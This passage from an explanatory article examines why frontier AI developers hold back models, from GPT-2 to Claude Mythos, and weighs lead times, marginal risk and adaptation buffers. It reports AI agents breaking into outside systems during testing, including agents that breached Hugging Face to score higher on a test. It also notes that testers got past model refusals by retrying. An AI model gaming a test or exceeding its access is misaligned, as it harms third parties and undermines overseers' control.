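# Delaying the release of a frontier AI model on safety grounds: what waiting achieves, and who answers for later misuse

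## What does it mean to hold back a model for safety?

An AI developer holds back a model, or places a hold on it, when it postpones a step it could otherwise take, such as training the model, using it in-house or selling it, because it judges the step unsafe. Delays for other reasons, such as a chip shortage or disappointing quality, are not holds, though the two can look alike from outside. The practice mostly concerns frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far.

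The first well-known case was in 2019, when OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, held back a text generator that was weak by today's standards. By late 2026, such holds had become fairly common at the largest developers. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, kept Claude Mythos from the public in spring 2026 for fear of cyberattacks. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, by the end of November the company had paused the training of its next model, the use of new models in its own research, and the general release of advanced models.

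### From training to the public

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. In pretraining, the first phase, the developer's computers adjust those numbers until the model predicts the next word of a text well. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) reports that GPT-2, the first well-known model to be held back, had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text. Developers now train the model further to make it a useful assistant and teach it to refuse some requests. The developer then tests the model, and its staff begin to work with it. This internal deployment can start long before any outsider sees the model. The next stage is general release, when any customer who accepts the ordinary terms can send the model requests and receive answers, but the file stays on the developer's servers. Some developers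 also publish the file itself, which is usually called releasing open weights. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model, and nobody can recall it.

A developer can stop at five places on this route. The earliest is before training, when there is not yet a model that could be stolen or take actions. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company wanted to protect the weights better against theft and to improve alignment, the fit between a model's behaviour and what people intend. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the decision. Outsiders can do little to check a hold of this kind. The blog Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pretraining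 begins. But the same post also notes that Anthropic's stock-market prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and that a false statement there carries legal risk.

A hold before internal deployment guards against damage the model could do from inside the company, where it may have access to code and computers. It also guards against the slower danger that the model helps build a stronger successor faster than anyone can check either of them. Under Anthropic's narrow version, staff wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before they use it for research on more capable ones. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* explains that safety work may begin as soon as the company has approved the model for internal use.

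Before general release, the concern shifts to misuse by the public. A great many people gain access at once, a few of them with bad intentions, and the developer relies on its safeguards: the model's trained refusals, monitoring, account checks, and misuse classifiers, which are separate programs that scan requests and answers and block or reroute dangerous ones. If these safeguards aren't ready when the model is, the developer can delay the release until they are. According to Business Today, this is why Anthropic put off the general release of some frontier models in November 2026.

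A developer may also release a model and withhold one function. OpenAI showed in March 2023 that GPT-4 could interpret images, but ordinary ChatGPT users had only the text version until that autumn. One worry was that people would use the model to identify strangers from photographs. This approach suits cases where the danger comes from a single capability, and it lets customers use the rest of the product.

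The last point at which a developer can hold back a model is before publishing its weights, because publication cannot be undone. Monitoring and classifiers run on the developer's servers, so they no longer apply once somebody runs the model elsewhere, and further training can remove the model's refusals. A leak has the same effect as publication. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days later.

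### Misuse and misbehaviour

People may misuse a model, or the model may misbehave without anyone asking it to. Developers often cite these risks together, but the remedies have little in common. Amodei (2026) makes roughly this distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that preventing someone from using a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. Keeping control of a model, he writes, depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well the developer can inspect its inner workings, and whether the developer will hold it back "when something looks wrong".

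Claude Mythos was a case of the first kind. According to Willison's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners so they could find and fix weaknesses in widely used software before attackers had a comparable tool. GPT-6.1 Astra was a case of the second kind. OpenAI halted its rollout in September 2026 because it had to weigh the model's capability against unauthorized behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

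Vetting customers is a sensible defence against misuse, but it does almost nothing about misbehaviour, because a model can misbehave without a malicious customer. KTVU lists break-ins at other organisations in 2026 by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which happened during the companies' own testing. A hold on general release alone would not have prevented them. OpenAI's response to its own incident suited the problem better. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman said the breach forced the company to pause training.

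The risk that people will misuse a model sometimes overlaps with the risk that the model itself will misbehave. A model that follows harmful instructions too readily is a misuse risk that comes from its training, and the same monitoring may catch both a criminal customer and an AI agent that acts outside its instructions. But a developer that says only that it is delaying a release "for safety" has not said which problem it needs to fix.

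### GPT-2, February to November 2019

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, it said it would not release the full model. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages, which trick people into giving up information such as passwords. It withheld the weights, training data and training code, and published a much smaller version. OpenAI had no GPT-2 service to sell, so this was a hold on weights in the strict sense.

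In its announcement, OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It expected that some researchers could reproduce the results, but hoped to limit who did so first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) lists the purposes of the delay as testing the model for bias, preparing for misuse, and letting society adapt.

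In May OpenAI called this method staged release, in which a developer releases a family of models one at a time and studies the effects of each before releasing the next. OpenAI had not planned its criteria in full detail, but it weighed, among other things, how easily various users could generate coherent text with each model size, how soon others would publish something similar, how people were using the smaller models, and how much legitimate demand there was. It reasoned that the May model was riskier than the February one, but that many others could already train an equivalent.

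| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | none given |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

(OpenAI at first gave the two smaller sizes as 117 and 345 million. The date of the last release is from Synced (2019).)

The scores come from a survey by researchers at Cornell University. In November, OpenAI used them to justify the final step of the release, because the largest model was barely more convincing than the one already public. In August, OpenAI had said that results like Cornell's made it more cautious. In one group of readers, 72% had judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. (A person had picked some of the samples to imitate a real disinformation operation, so the 72% reflects a human and a machine working together.)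 The two conclusions are compatible, because the first concerned how convincing GPT-2 was and the second how much more convincing the largest version was than the one already public. But a developer that compares each model only with the last one can end up releasing a far more convincing model through a series of small increases.

OpenAI's other worry was detection. It built a program that recognised about 95% of the largest model's output, but judged this too low for the program to be used alone. In August it had estimated that a deployed detector would need to reach 99.9% to 99.99%. To see why, suppose that one in a hundred texts on a website is machine-written, and that a detector misclassifies 5% of machine-written texts and 5% of human-written ones. Out of 10,000 texts, it would flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and 495 of the 9,900 human-written ones, so people would have written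 about five in six of the flagged texts.

OpenAI reported "no strong evidence" of misuse by November, though it had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that misuse was possible by fine-tuning the model (training it further on selected texts) to produce synthetic propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism. The delay probably doesn't explain the lack of observed misuse, because the 774-million-parameter model, which was nearly as convincing, had been public since August and no wave of abuse followed. More likely, text generators of that strength were not yet very useful to people with bad intentions. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as the output grew more reliable, and admitted that it could not know of every threat.

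By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-size model. Two master's students at Brown University published one late that summer. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report in *OpenGPT-2* that the students had no previous experience in language modelling. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from another laboratory, rebuilt the training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had recommended, and needed about $50,000 worth of computing time. On most datasets, their model predicted text about as well as the original. They also used the text encoder that OpenAI had published with its small models, so the staged release had made copying a little easier.

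The students argued that the hold depended on GPT-2 being hard to reproduce, which it was not, and that defenders needed such models to counter machine-written text. OpenAI's lead time, the time between a model being ready and an equivalent without comparable safeguards becoming freely available, was about six months. The hold failed to keep GPT-2 scarce, but six months was close to the result expected from what OpenAI had said in February.

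Commentators immediately disagreed about whether OpenAI should withhold GPT-2. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), published the day after the announcement, made a case for release because that side had so far received little thoughtful input. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the hold, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

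The most persistent criticism of the GPT-2 hold is that it was publicity. Tech Trenches links it to Anthropic's 2026 announcements and notes how often that year's warnings came close to a product launch or financing event, though it concedes that it cannot prove anyone timed them. It says OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous to release in full, but OpenAI's wording in February 2019 was milder, and the company released the weights nine months later. Still, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it had hand-picked the impressive samples in its announcement, and withholding the model did not make them less interesting. A hold can be sincere and also good advertising, so knowing the motive does little to show whether the safety reason was sound. Willison writes that calling Claude Mythos too dangerous to release builds buzz, but he expects the caution was warranted anyway.

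### GPT-4 and the first Claude

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. The company's GPT-4 system card (2023), which describes the model's risks, says it used the months between to evaluate the model, test it adversarially (by trying to provoke harmful answers), and fix problems. OpenAI had not announced that it was holding the model back, and it is hard to say how much of that time was caution and how much was the normal work of finishing a product.

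Anthropic trained its first Claude in the spring of 2022. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it wrote that it had put safety research with the model ahead of public release, and that it began to deploy Claude once the gap to the best publicly available systems had narrowed. Anthropic did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, a motive that does not fit well under either misuse or misbehaviour.

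### From single decisions to written rules

In each of these cases, the developer decided after the model was finished. From 2023 onwards, the large companies began to write down in advance what would make them delay a release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was inspired by the biosafety standards of American laboratories, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg. In early 2025, the policy sorted models into safety levels. A level 2 model might give instructions for a biological weapon, but unreliably and in no more detail than a web search. A level 3 model could significantly help a user with basic technical knowledge to make or deploy one. For a level 3 model, Anthropic had to protect its code more strongly and block dangerous answers. If it could not do so at once, it had to deliberately weaken the model or postpone the release.

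Anthropic had to apply the rule in February 2025, when members of its safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, soon to go on sale, might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were preparing their own launches, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. The written policy had set a threshold, and the consequence of crossing it, before the commercial pressure arrived. OpenAI had no such policy in 2019. However, Anthropic still ran the tests, interpreted the results and controlled the rule.

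That last point has drawn the most criticism. When Anthropic and OpenAI slowed parts of their work in the summer of 2026, the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the field needed predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Since 2025, a California law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish a safety framework. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for this law, separate from its own policy. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, takes this as a sign that a company will, if necessary, submit one document for the law and keep another "for real".

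## How does waiting reduce risk, and by how much?

Delaying a model can reduce misuse in three ways. Criminals get the model later. The developer has time to improve its safeguards, so the model does less harm once released. Software companies, hospitals, banks and governments can also prepare for the new capability, which protects them whoever releases it.

A later start and better safeguards help only while the developer is ahead of its competitors, because after that a criminal can use an equivalent model from one of them. Preparation remains useful after the lead ends, so even a small amount can be very valuable.

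### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to compare the three effects. It is an illustration, not an estimate of any real model's harm.

Let h be the marginal harm per month, meaning the harm that the model's availability adds to what people could already do with other tools. Let L be the lead time in months, after which the developer's model adds no further harm. If the developer releases the model immediately, it adds hL units of harm in total. If the developer waits D months, with D shorter than L, and the model then adds h′ units a month, the total is h′(L − D). The difference between the two totals is the harm avoided:

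Harm avoided = hD + (h − h′)(L − D)

The hD term is the harm that would have happened during the wait. The rest is the harm that better safeguards prevent between the release and the arrival of an equivalent model.

Suppose immediate release adds 10 units of harm a month (h) for six months (L), or 60 units in total. If the developer waits two months and changes nothing, it avoids 20 units. If it uses those two months to halve the monthly harm, it avoids 40.

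Preparation during the wait can reduce harm further. Suppose that once equivalent models have spread, people use them to cause 10 units of harm a month for 24 months. If preparation cuts that harm by only 10%, it prevents 24 units, more than the idle wait did. But preparation counts as a benefit of the delay only if it would not have happened otherwise. A bank might have strengthened its systems anyway, and a developer can warn people about a capability without holding the model back. Holding it back can add a period in which defenders work with the model while attackers cannot.

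The formula stops working when D exceeds L. The developer has then avoided all 60 units, and more waiting cannot avoid any more of them:

| Delay in months (L = 6) | Harm avoided by an idle wait | Harm avoided if the wait halves monthly harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 35 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 |
| 6 | 60 | 60 |
| 9 | 60 | 60 |

One month of work that actually halves the harm prevents more harm than three idle months, which would prevent 30 units. After the sixth month, only further preparation could justify delaying release. Even that justification is doubtful, because attackers have the capability by then, while some defenders still lack the model. Further delay also keeps the model's benefits from the public for longer.

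The example is too simple. It counts postponed misuse as avoided misuse. That is about right for a scammer who works every day and loses two months' use of a better tool, but a group that plans a single attack may just carry it out two months later. The example also treats harm as a steady flow. For a catastrophe, 10 units a month might mean a one-in-a-thousand chance each month of an event that causes 10,000 units of harm. The average is the same, but most delays would then prevent no observable harm.

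L may also depend on the delay, because rivals may speed up or slow down in response. Once a model is on sale, other developers can also train their own models on its answers (distillation), so releasing it later may delay the arrival of an equivalent model.

The case for slowing down AI development depends largely on whether developers can use the extra time productively. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody had a good answer to the question "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks today's models are strong enough, and that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. However, he is describing an industry-wide slowdown, mainly to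 deal with misbehaviour by AI models. When all developers slow down together, competitors' equivalent models also arrive later, whereas a company that waits alone gains only as much time as its existing lead allows.

### Marginal risk, and why it is hard to measure

The most uncertain number in the formula is h. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that debates about misuse often leave out marginal risk, which they define as how much open-weight models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or existing technology, such as web search. The same comparison applies to delaying a release. If a model gives an alarming answer that anyone could find with a search engine, withholding it prevents very little.

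*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists six steps for assessing the risk a model adds. The analyst specifies the threat, estimates the risk without the model, examines existing defences, provides evidence of the added risk, assesses how hard that added risk is to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

Criminals already send vast numbers of phishing messages, and filters already stop many of them, so an analyst would have to measure any added risk from a model against that baseline. Showing that the model can write a convincing phishing message is only a small part of this analysis. The analyst also needs to know how many more people would lose money and whether filters could adapt.

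Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, biological weapons, disinformation and scams, and found that most studies did not clearly assess the marginal risk. They think this explains why the debate has been so heated, since researchers were examining different steps under different assumptions. They concluded that the evidence was weak, which does not show that the risk was low. Writing in February 2024, they expected the risk to change as models and defences improved.

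Measuring even part of h takes a lot of work, as the example of biological weapons shows. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial run in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The researchers split 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI tools. The other group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

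The trial lasted eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them a protocol or told them which materials to choose. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. More of the AI group succeeded in growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it.

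Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why models that do well on biology tests helped so little. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not notice such mistakes. Handling cells is also a manual skill that is easier to learn by watching, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

But the trial may have missed a real effect of AI. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people finished, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an analysis they had not planned, they pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI was a hindrance, to 2.62. A very large effect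 on novices is therefore unlikely, at least for models of that period, but an effect large enough to matter is still possible.

Even a precise result would give only one part of h. The expected harm also depends on how many people would try to make a weapon and how much damage they would do if they succeeded, and no laboratory trial can measure either. This trial also provided the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and it did not test experienced biologists or the stronger models that followed. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

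### How long is the lead?

Lead time is easier to measure than harm, though estimates of it vary. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compares open-weight models with the best closed ones on an index that combines many standard tests. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, measured hacking ability alone (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later comparison of the same ability. Amodei's figures, which Mathur reports, are a chief executive's estimates with no published method.

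| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open and closed models, general capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, general capability | 4 months |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Open and closed models, hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 6–7 months |
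| Mathur, on Amodei's estimate | Leading US companies | A few months |
| Mathur, on Amodei's estimate | US and Chinese models | 6–12 months |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short hacking tasks, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that require about ten years' experience. On these, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In the second, models had to break into simulated networks that nobody was defending. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives the network result less weight because it had fewer such tests.

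Safeguards did little to stop AISI's testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past these refusals by retrying a few times.

The true lag may be longer than the headline figures suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, possibly because developers can train their models to do well on tests they have seen. But the post also notes that private testers often use outside companies to host the open models, and faults in that hosting can make the models look worse than they are.

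The gap also seems to grow with the difficulty of the task. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which also tested GLM-5.2, judged it probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and AISI then jointly tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but could not reach the hardest levels of a test based on 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's code.

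After Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, Epoch AI's combined measure put the model six to seven months behind the closed frontier, but a single test can suggest there is no gap. At the announcement, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, and beat both Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it came behind both on a test that required working attacks. Z.ai also held back the model's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, so an American company's lead depends partly on how cautious its Chinese competitors are.

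None of these figures measures L exactly. The measured lags run from one public release to another, so they leave out any time a finished model spends in-house, such as GPT-4's seven months. When a rival American company catches up, the developer's lead ends only if the rival's model has weaker safeguards. Past averages also may not hold after a sudden advance. AISI warned that although open models had matched the closed models of February 2026, this did not show how soon they would match the much larger jumps of that April.

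A six-week hold, with the same invented harm of 10 units a month, gives a rough idea of what the measurements imply. An idle wait avoids 15 units whether L is four months or twelve, but that is 38% of the total harm in the first case and 13% in the second. If the developer also halves the monthly harm, the hold avoids 27.5 units with a four-month lead and 67.5 with a twelve-month lead. A longer lead makes work on safeguards more valuable because the improvement lasts longer before criminals can go elsewhere.

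### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that if an equivalent model will arrive anyway, how people use the time before then matters more than keeping the first model scarce. She calls the gap between the frontier and widely available models an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can still strengthen their defences.

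The buffer exists because the cost of any given level of performance keeps falling. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, break this down into two steps. Hardware determines how much computation an investment buys, and training methods determine how much performance that computation produces. Performance is p = f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the investment, f_h stands for the hardware and f_a for the methods, both of which improve over time.

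Reportedly, the computation per dollar from AI chips doubled about every two years, and better methods halved the computation needed for a standard image-recognition task every nine months. Together, these trends would cut the cost of training by a factor of about 3.6 a year, from $1,000 to roughly $6 in four years. The actual cost of training a program to 93% accuracy on that task fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

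As costs fall, more people can afford a given capability (what Pilz and colleagues call the access effect), and the biggest investors get more for their money and move further ahead (the performance effect). Large companies therefore tend to discover each dangerous capability first, which gives defenders time to prepare before it spreads to others.

The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) is less confident that the leaders will stay ahead. It describes research in which each extra dollar of computing brings less improvement, so cheaply trained models gradually approach the best ones. If that is right, leading developers will have less time before others catch up, and delaying a release will reduce risk by less.

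Toner's essay argues against the view that only a lasting clampdown on access can prevent catastrophic misuse. She distinguishes controlling the most advanced models of the day from controlling a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. The most advanced models need huge computing clusters and may remain expensive, but a fixed capability gets cheaper every year, so the authorities would have to watch more and more people and still miss more of them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons, at enormous cost, because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, but AI has no ingredient that stays so scarce.

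Toner favours limited delay. A buffer grows if the dangerous capability spreads later or if people see it coming earlier, and she supports both. Holding back open weights clearly delays the spread, because it withholds the file others would use. Holding back a hosted model delays it less, since other developers can keep working on their own versions. It adds to the buffer mostly through the warning it gives and any early access for defenders.

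*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) discusses what people should do with the time and distinguishes three kinds of measure, using targeted phishing as an example. Avoidance makes the attack harder to attempt, for instance if a company hides its employees' contact details. Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, through staff training or warnings about suspicious messages. Remedy limits the damage after an attack succeeds. A company might keep some false documents on its servers so that a thief cannot trust what he has stolen. None of these measures depends on which model wrote the message, so preparation remains useful after equivalent models spread.

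The obvious objection is that the buffer may be too short. Four to seven months may be enough to change a password policy, but not to rebuild the computer systems of a hospital or a water company. Toner accepts this. She expects that very fast progress, with several new threats at once, could overwhelm any attempt to adapt. She also points out that someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, in which case there would be no buffer at all.

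The time gained by a delay can also be wasted. Bernardi and colleagues note that some adaptation happens spontaneously but that it usually takes deliberate effort. Pedestrian deaths in Britain fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, not only because people grew more careful. A developer that announces a delay can't make a power company act on the warning. In the worked example, the 24 units are available only if somebody does the work of adapting.

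Adaptation mainly helps against misuse. Toner is much less optimistic that it would work against out-of-control models, because people have long dealt with criminals using new tools but have no experience with machines more capable than humans.

### Which defences can improve in time?

The case for a delay is strongest for software flaws, because once a defender with early access, such as one of Anthropic's partners for Claude Mythos, has fixed a flaw, nobody can use it against an updated computer. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, writes in *The zero-days are numbered* that the industry had only ever fought attackers to a draw and that defenders now "have a chance to win, decisively". Mozilla is well placed to fix flaws, though, because it controls its own code and has a full-time security team.

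A fix protects people only once they have installed it, and publishing one can show attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic found that frontier models can turn fixes into working attacks, a job that used to require scarce experts. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could do the same with Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users, for about $1,000 each. Finding flaws during a hold may therefore do little good if the updates reach users after an equivalent model is out, and it may do none for old equipment that nobody updates.

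Biological weapons are much harder to prepare for. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker, so even a better model may not be enough for defenders. Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, detecting outbreaks sooner, and developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens. A company that makes DNA can tighten its checks within months, but a universal flu vaccine will not be ready within the lead time of any one model.

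That makes early forecasts especially valuable in biology. In 2025 Toner judged that models would soon help novices create known pathogens and that the buffer for this had already begun, citing OpenAI's own statement that its models were on the cusp of this capability. The trial by Hong and colleagues, which began that summer, suggests that the capability had not clearly arrived. But a warning needs to come early if the defence takes years, so that result is no reason to think she was wrong to treat the buffer as under way.

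When defences are slow, a developer has to rely more on its own safeguards, and the final months of its lead matter more. A single successful attack could also outweigh every other consideration. Pilz and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare ways to restrict the spread of capabilities that strongly favour the attacker. The case against long-term controls is weaker where no adequate defence exists, because adaptation is then a poor substitute for them.

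Fraud is different because the harm comes from a large number of small attacks. Banks and email providers can measure their losses and adjust quickly. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) describes defensive models that learn normal activity and known patterns of phishing and card fraud, and flag departures from normal activity. But criminals adjust too, and no update ends the problem the way a fix can close a software flaw. If the developer gives it access, a bank can use the delay to train its systems on messages from the new model, but it will still have to learn from real attacks after the release.

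Defenders have less evidence to act on when a model is used for persuasion, because there is often no stolen money to count and no clear moment when the harm occurs. For election manipulation, Bernardi and colleagues suggest laws against interference, checks that social media accounts belong to real people, labels that record where an image came from, public awareness campaigns, and, in extreme cases, a new vote. Most of these need legislation or the cooperation of many companies, and are unlikely to be ready within a few months. A short delay can still help if it moves the release past a particular election, because attackers then can't use the model to influence that vote.

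## What did holding back Claude Mythos achieve?

Anthropic gave selected defenders a head start of roughly two to four months by holding back Claude Mythos, and they used it to find thousands of serious software flaws. But most of the flaws Anthropic had reported in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, were probably still unrepaired when a version of the model went on general sale. Nobody knows how many attacks the delay prevented, but it is the best-documented delay so far because Anthropic published running counts of its results and outsiders examined them.

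### From February to June 2026

Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei said Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February. Anthropic (2026) later disclosed that it began running an early version on open-source software that month to look for security flaws.

Developers fixed some flaws before the public had heard of the model. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Willison traced the fix to 25 March. The next day, Fortune reported that Anthropic had left drafts of a blog post about Mythos in a public database. The leak did not include the model itself.

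Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April and gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing. On 2 June it said it would add about 150 more. On 9 June it put Claude Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards, on general sale, but a US government order interrupted that release three days later.

The length of the hold is uncertain. Constantin puts it at four months, counting from February, but as with GPT-4, some of that time would have been spent on ordinary testing and product work anyway. If Anthropic would otherwise have released Mythos on the day of its announcement, the hold lasted nine weeks.

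### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), claimed that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic expected other developers, including less careful ones, to reach the same level soon. It wanted the makers of important software to search their code for flaws before then. It also needed safeguards to block the most dangerous answers, and planned to test them on a weaker model before relying on them for one like Mythos.

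Anthropic was blunter in its 22 May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). It wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model, and that this was why it had not yet released one.

thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, accepted the case for withholding the model. If anyone with a credit card could use it, he argued, attackers would gain a huge supply of unknown flaws in essentially all software. He admitted that he was taking Anthropic's word for this, but thought a bluff would quickly have backfired, since the largest technology and security companies had joined the project and could see for themselves.

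Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* suggested that the talk of danger may have been marketing, or a cover for a shortage of the computing power needed to serve such a large model to the public. If there was a shortage, Anthropic gave up less by waiting. The article offered no direct evidence for either suspicion. Anthropic was able to put Fable 5 on general sale in June, but that does not rule out an earlier shortage, since a company can add computing power in two months.

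### Who got the model

The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, the chip maker Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports much of the world's open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

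The June expansion covered industries mostly missing from the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the new members came from more than 15 countries and had to meet security requirements first. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Partners mainly searched their own code. In the May report, Anthropic said the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries and protects web traffic for other companies, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, with fewer false alarms than it expects from human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of Firefox. Anthropic gave no total for how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed, so this part of the project, the larger of the two, is harder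 to judge.

### From a suspected flaw to an installed fix

Anthropic itself searched open-source projects, and published its numbers for each step.

The model first reads a project's code and lists every distinct crash or suspected flaw as a candidate. By 22 May, it had scanned more than 1,000 projects and found 23,019 candidates, of which it rated 6,202 as high or critical. One of these was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. It would have let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a website is genuine, and so run a convincing copy of a bank's site.

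People at one of six outside security firms, or occasionally at Anthropic, then check each candidate by trying to reproduce the flaw and rating its severity again. They had checked 1,752 of the 6,202. Of these, 1,587 (90.6%) were real, and 1,094 (62.4%) were both real and as serious as the model had rated them. Nobody had yet checked the other 4,450, which accounts for most of the drop at this step. Anthropic calculated that the full set would yield nearly 3,900 serious flaws, which assumes that the same share of the unchecked candidates are real and serious.

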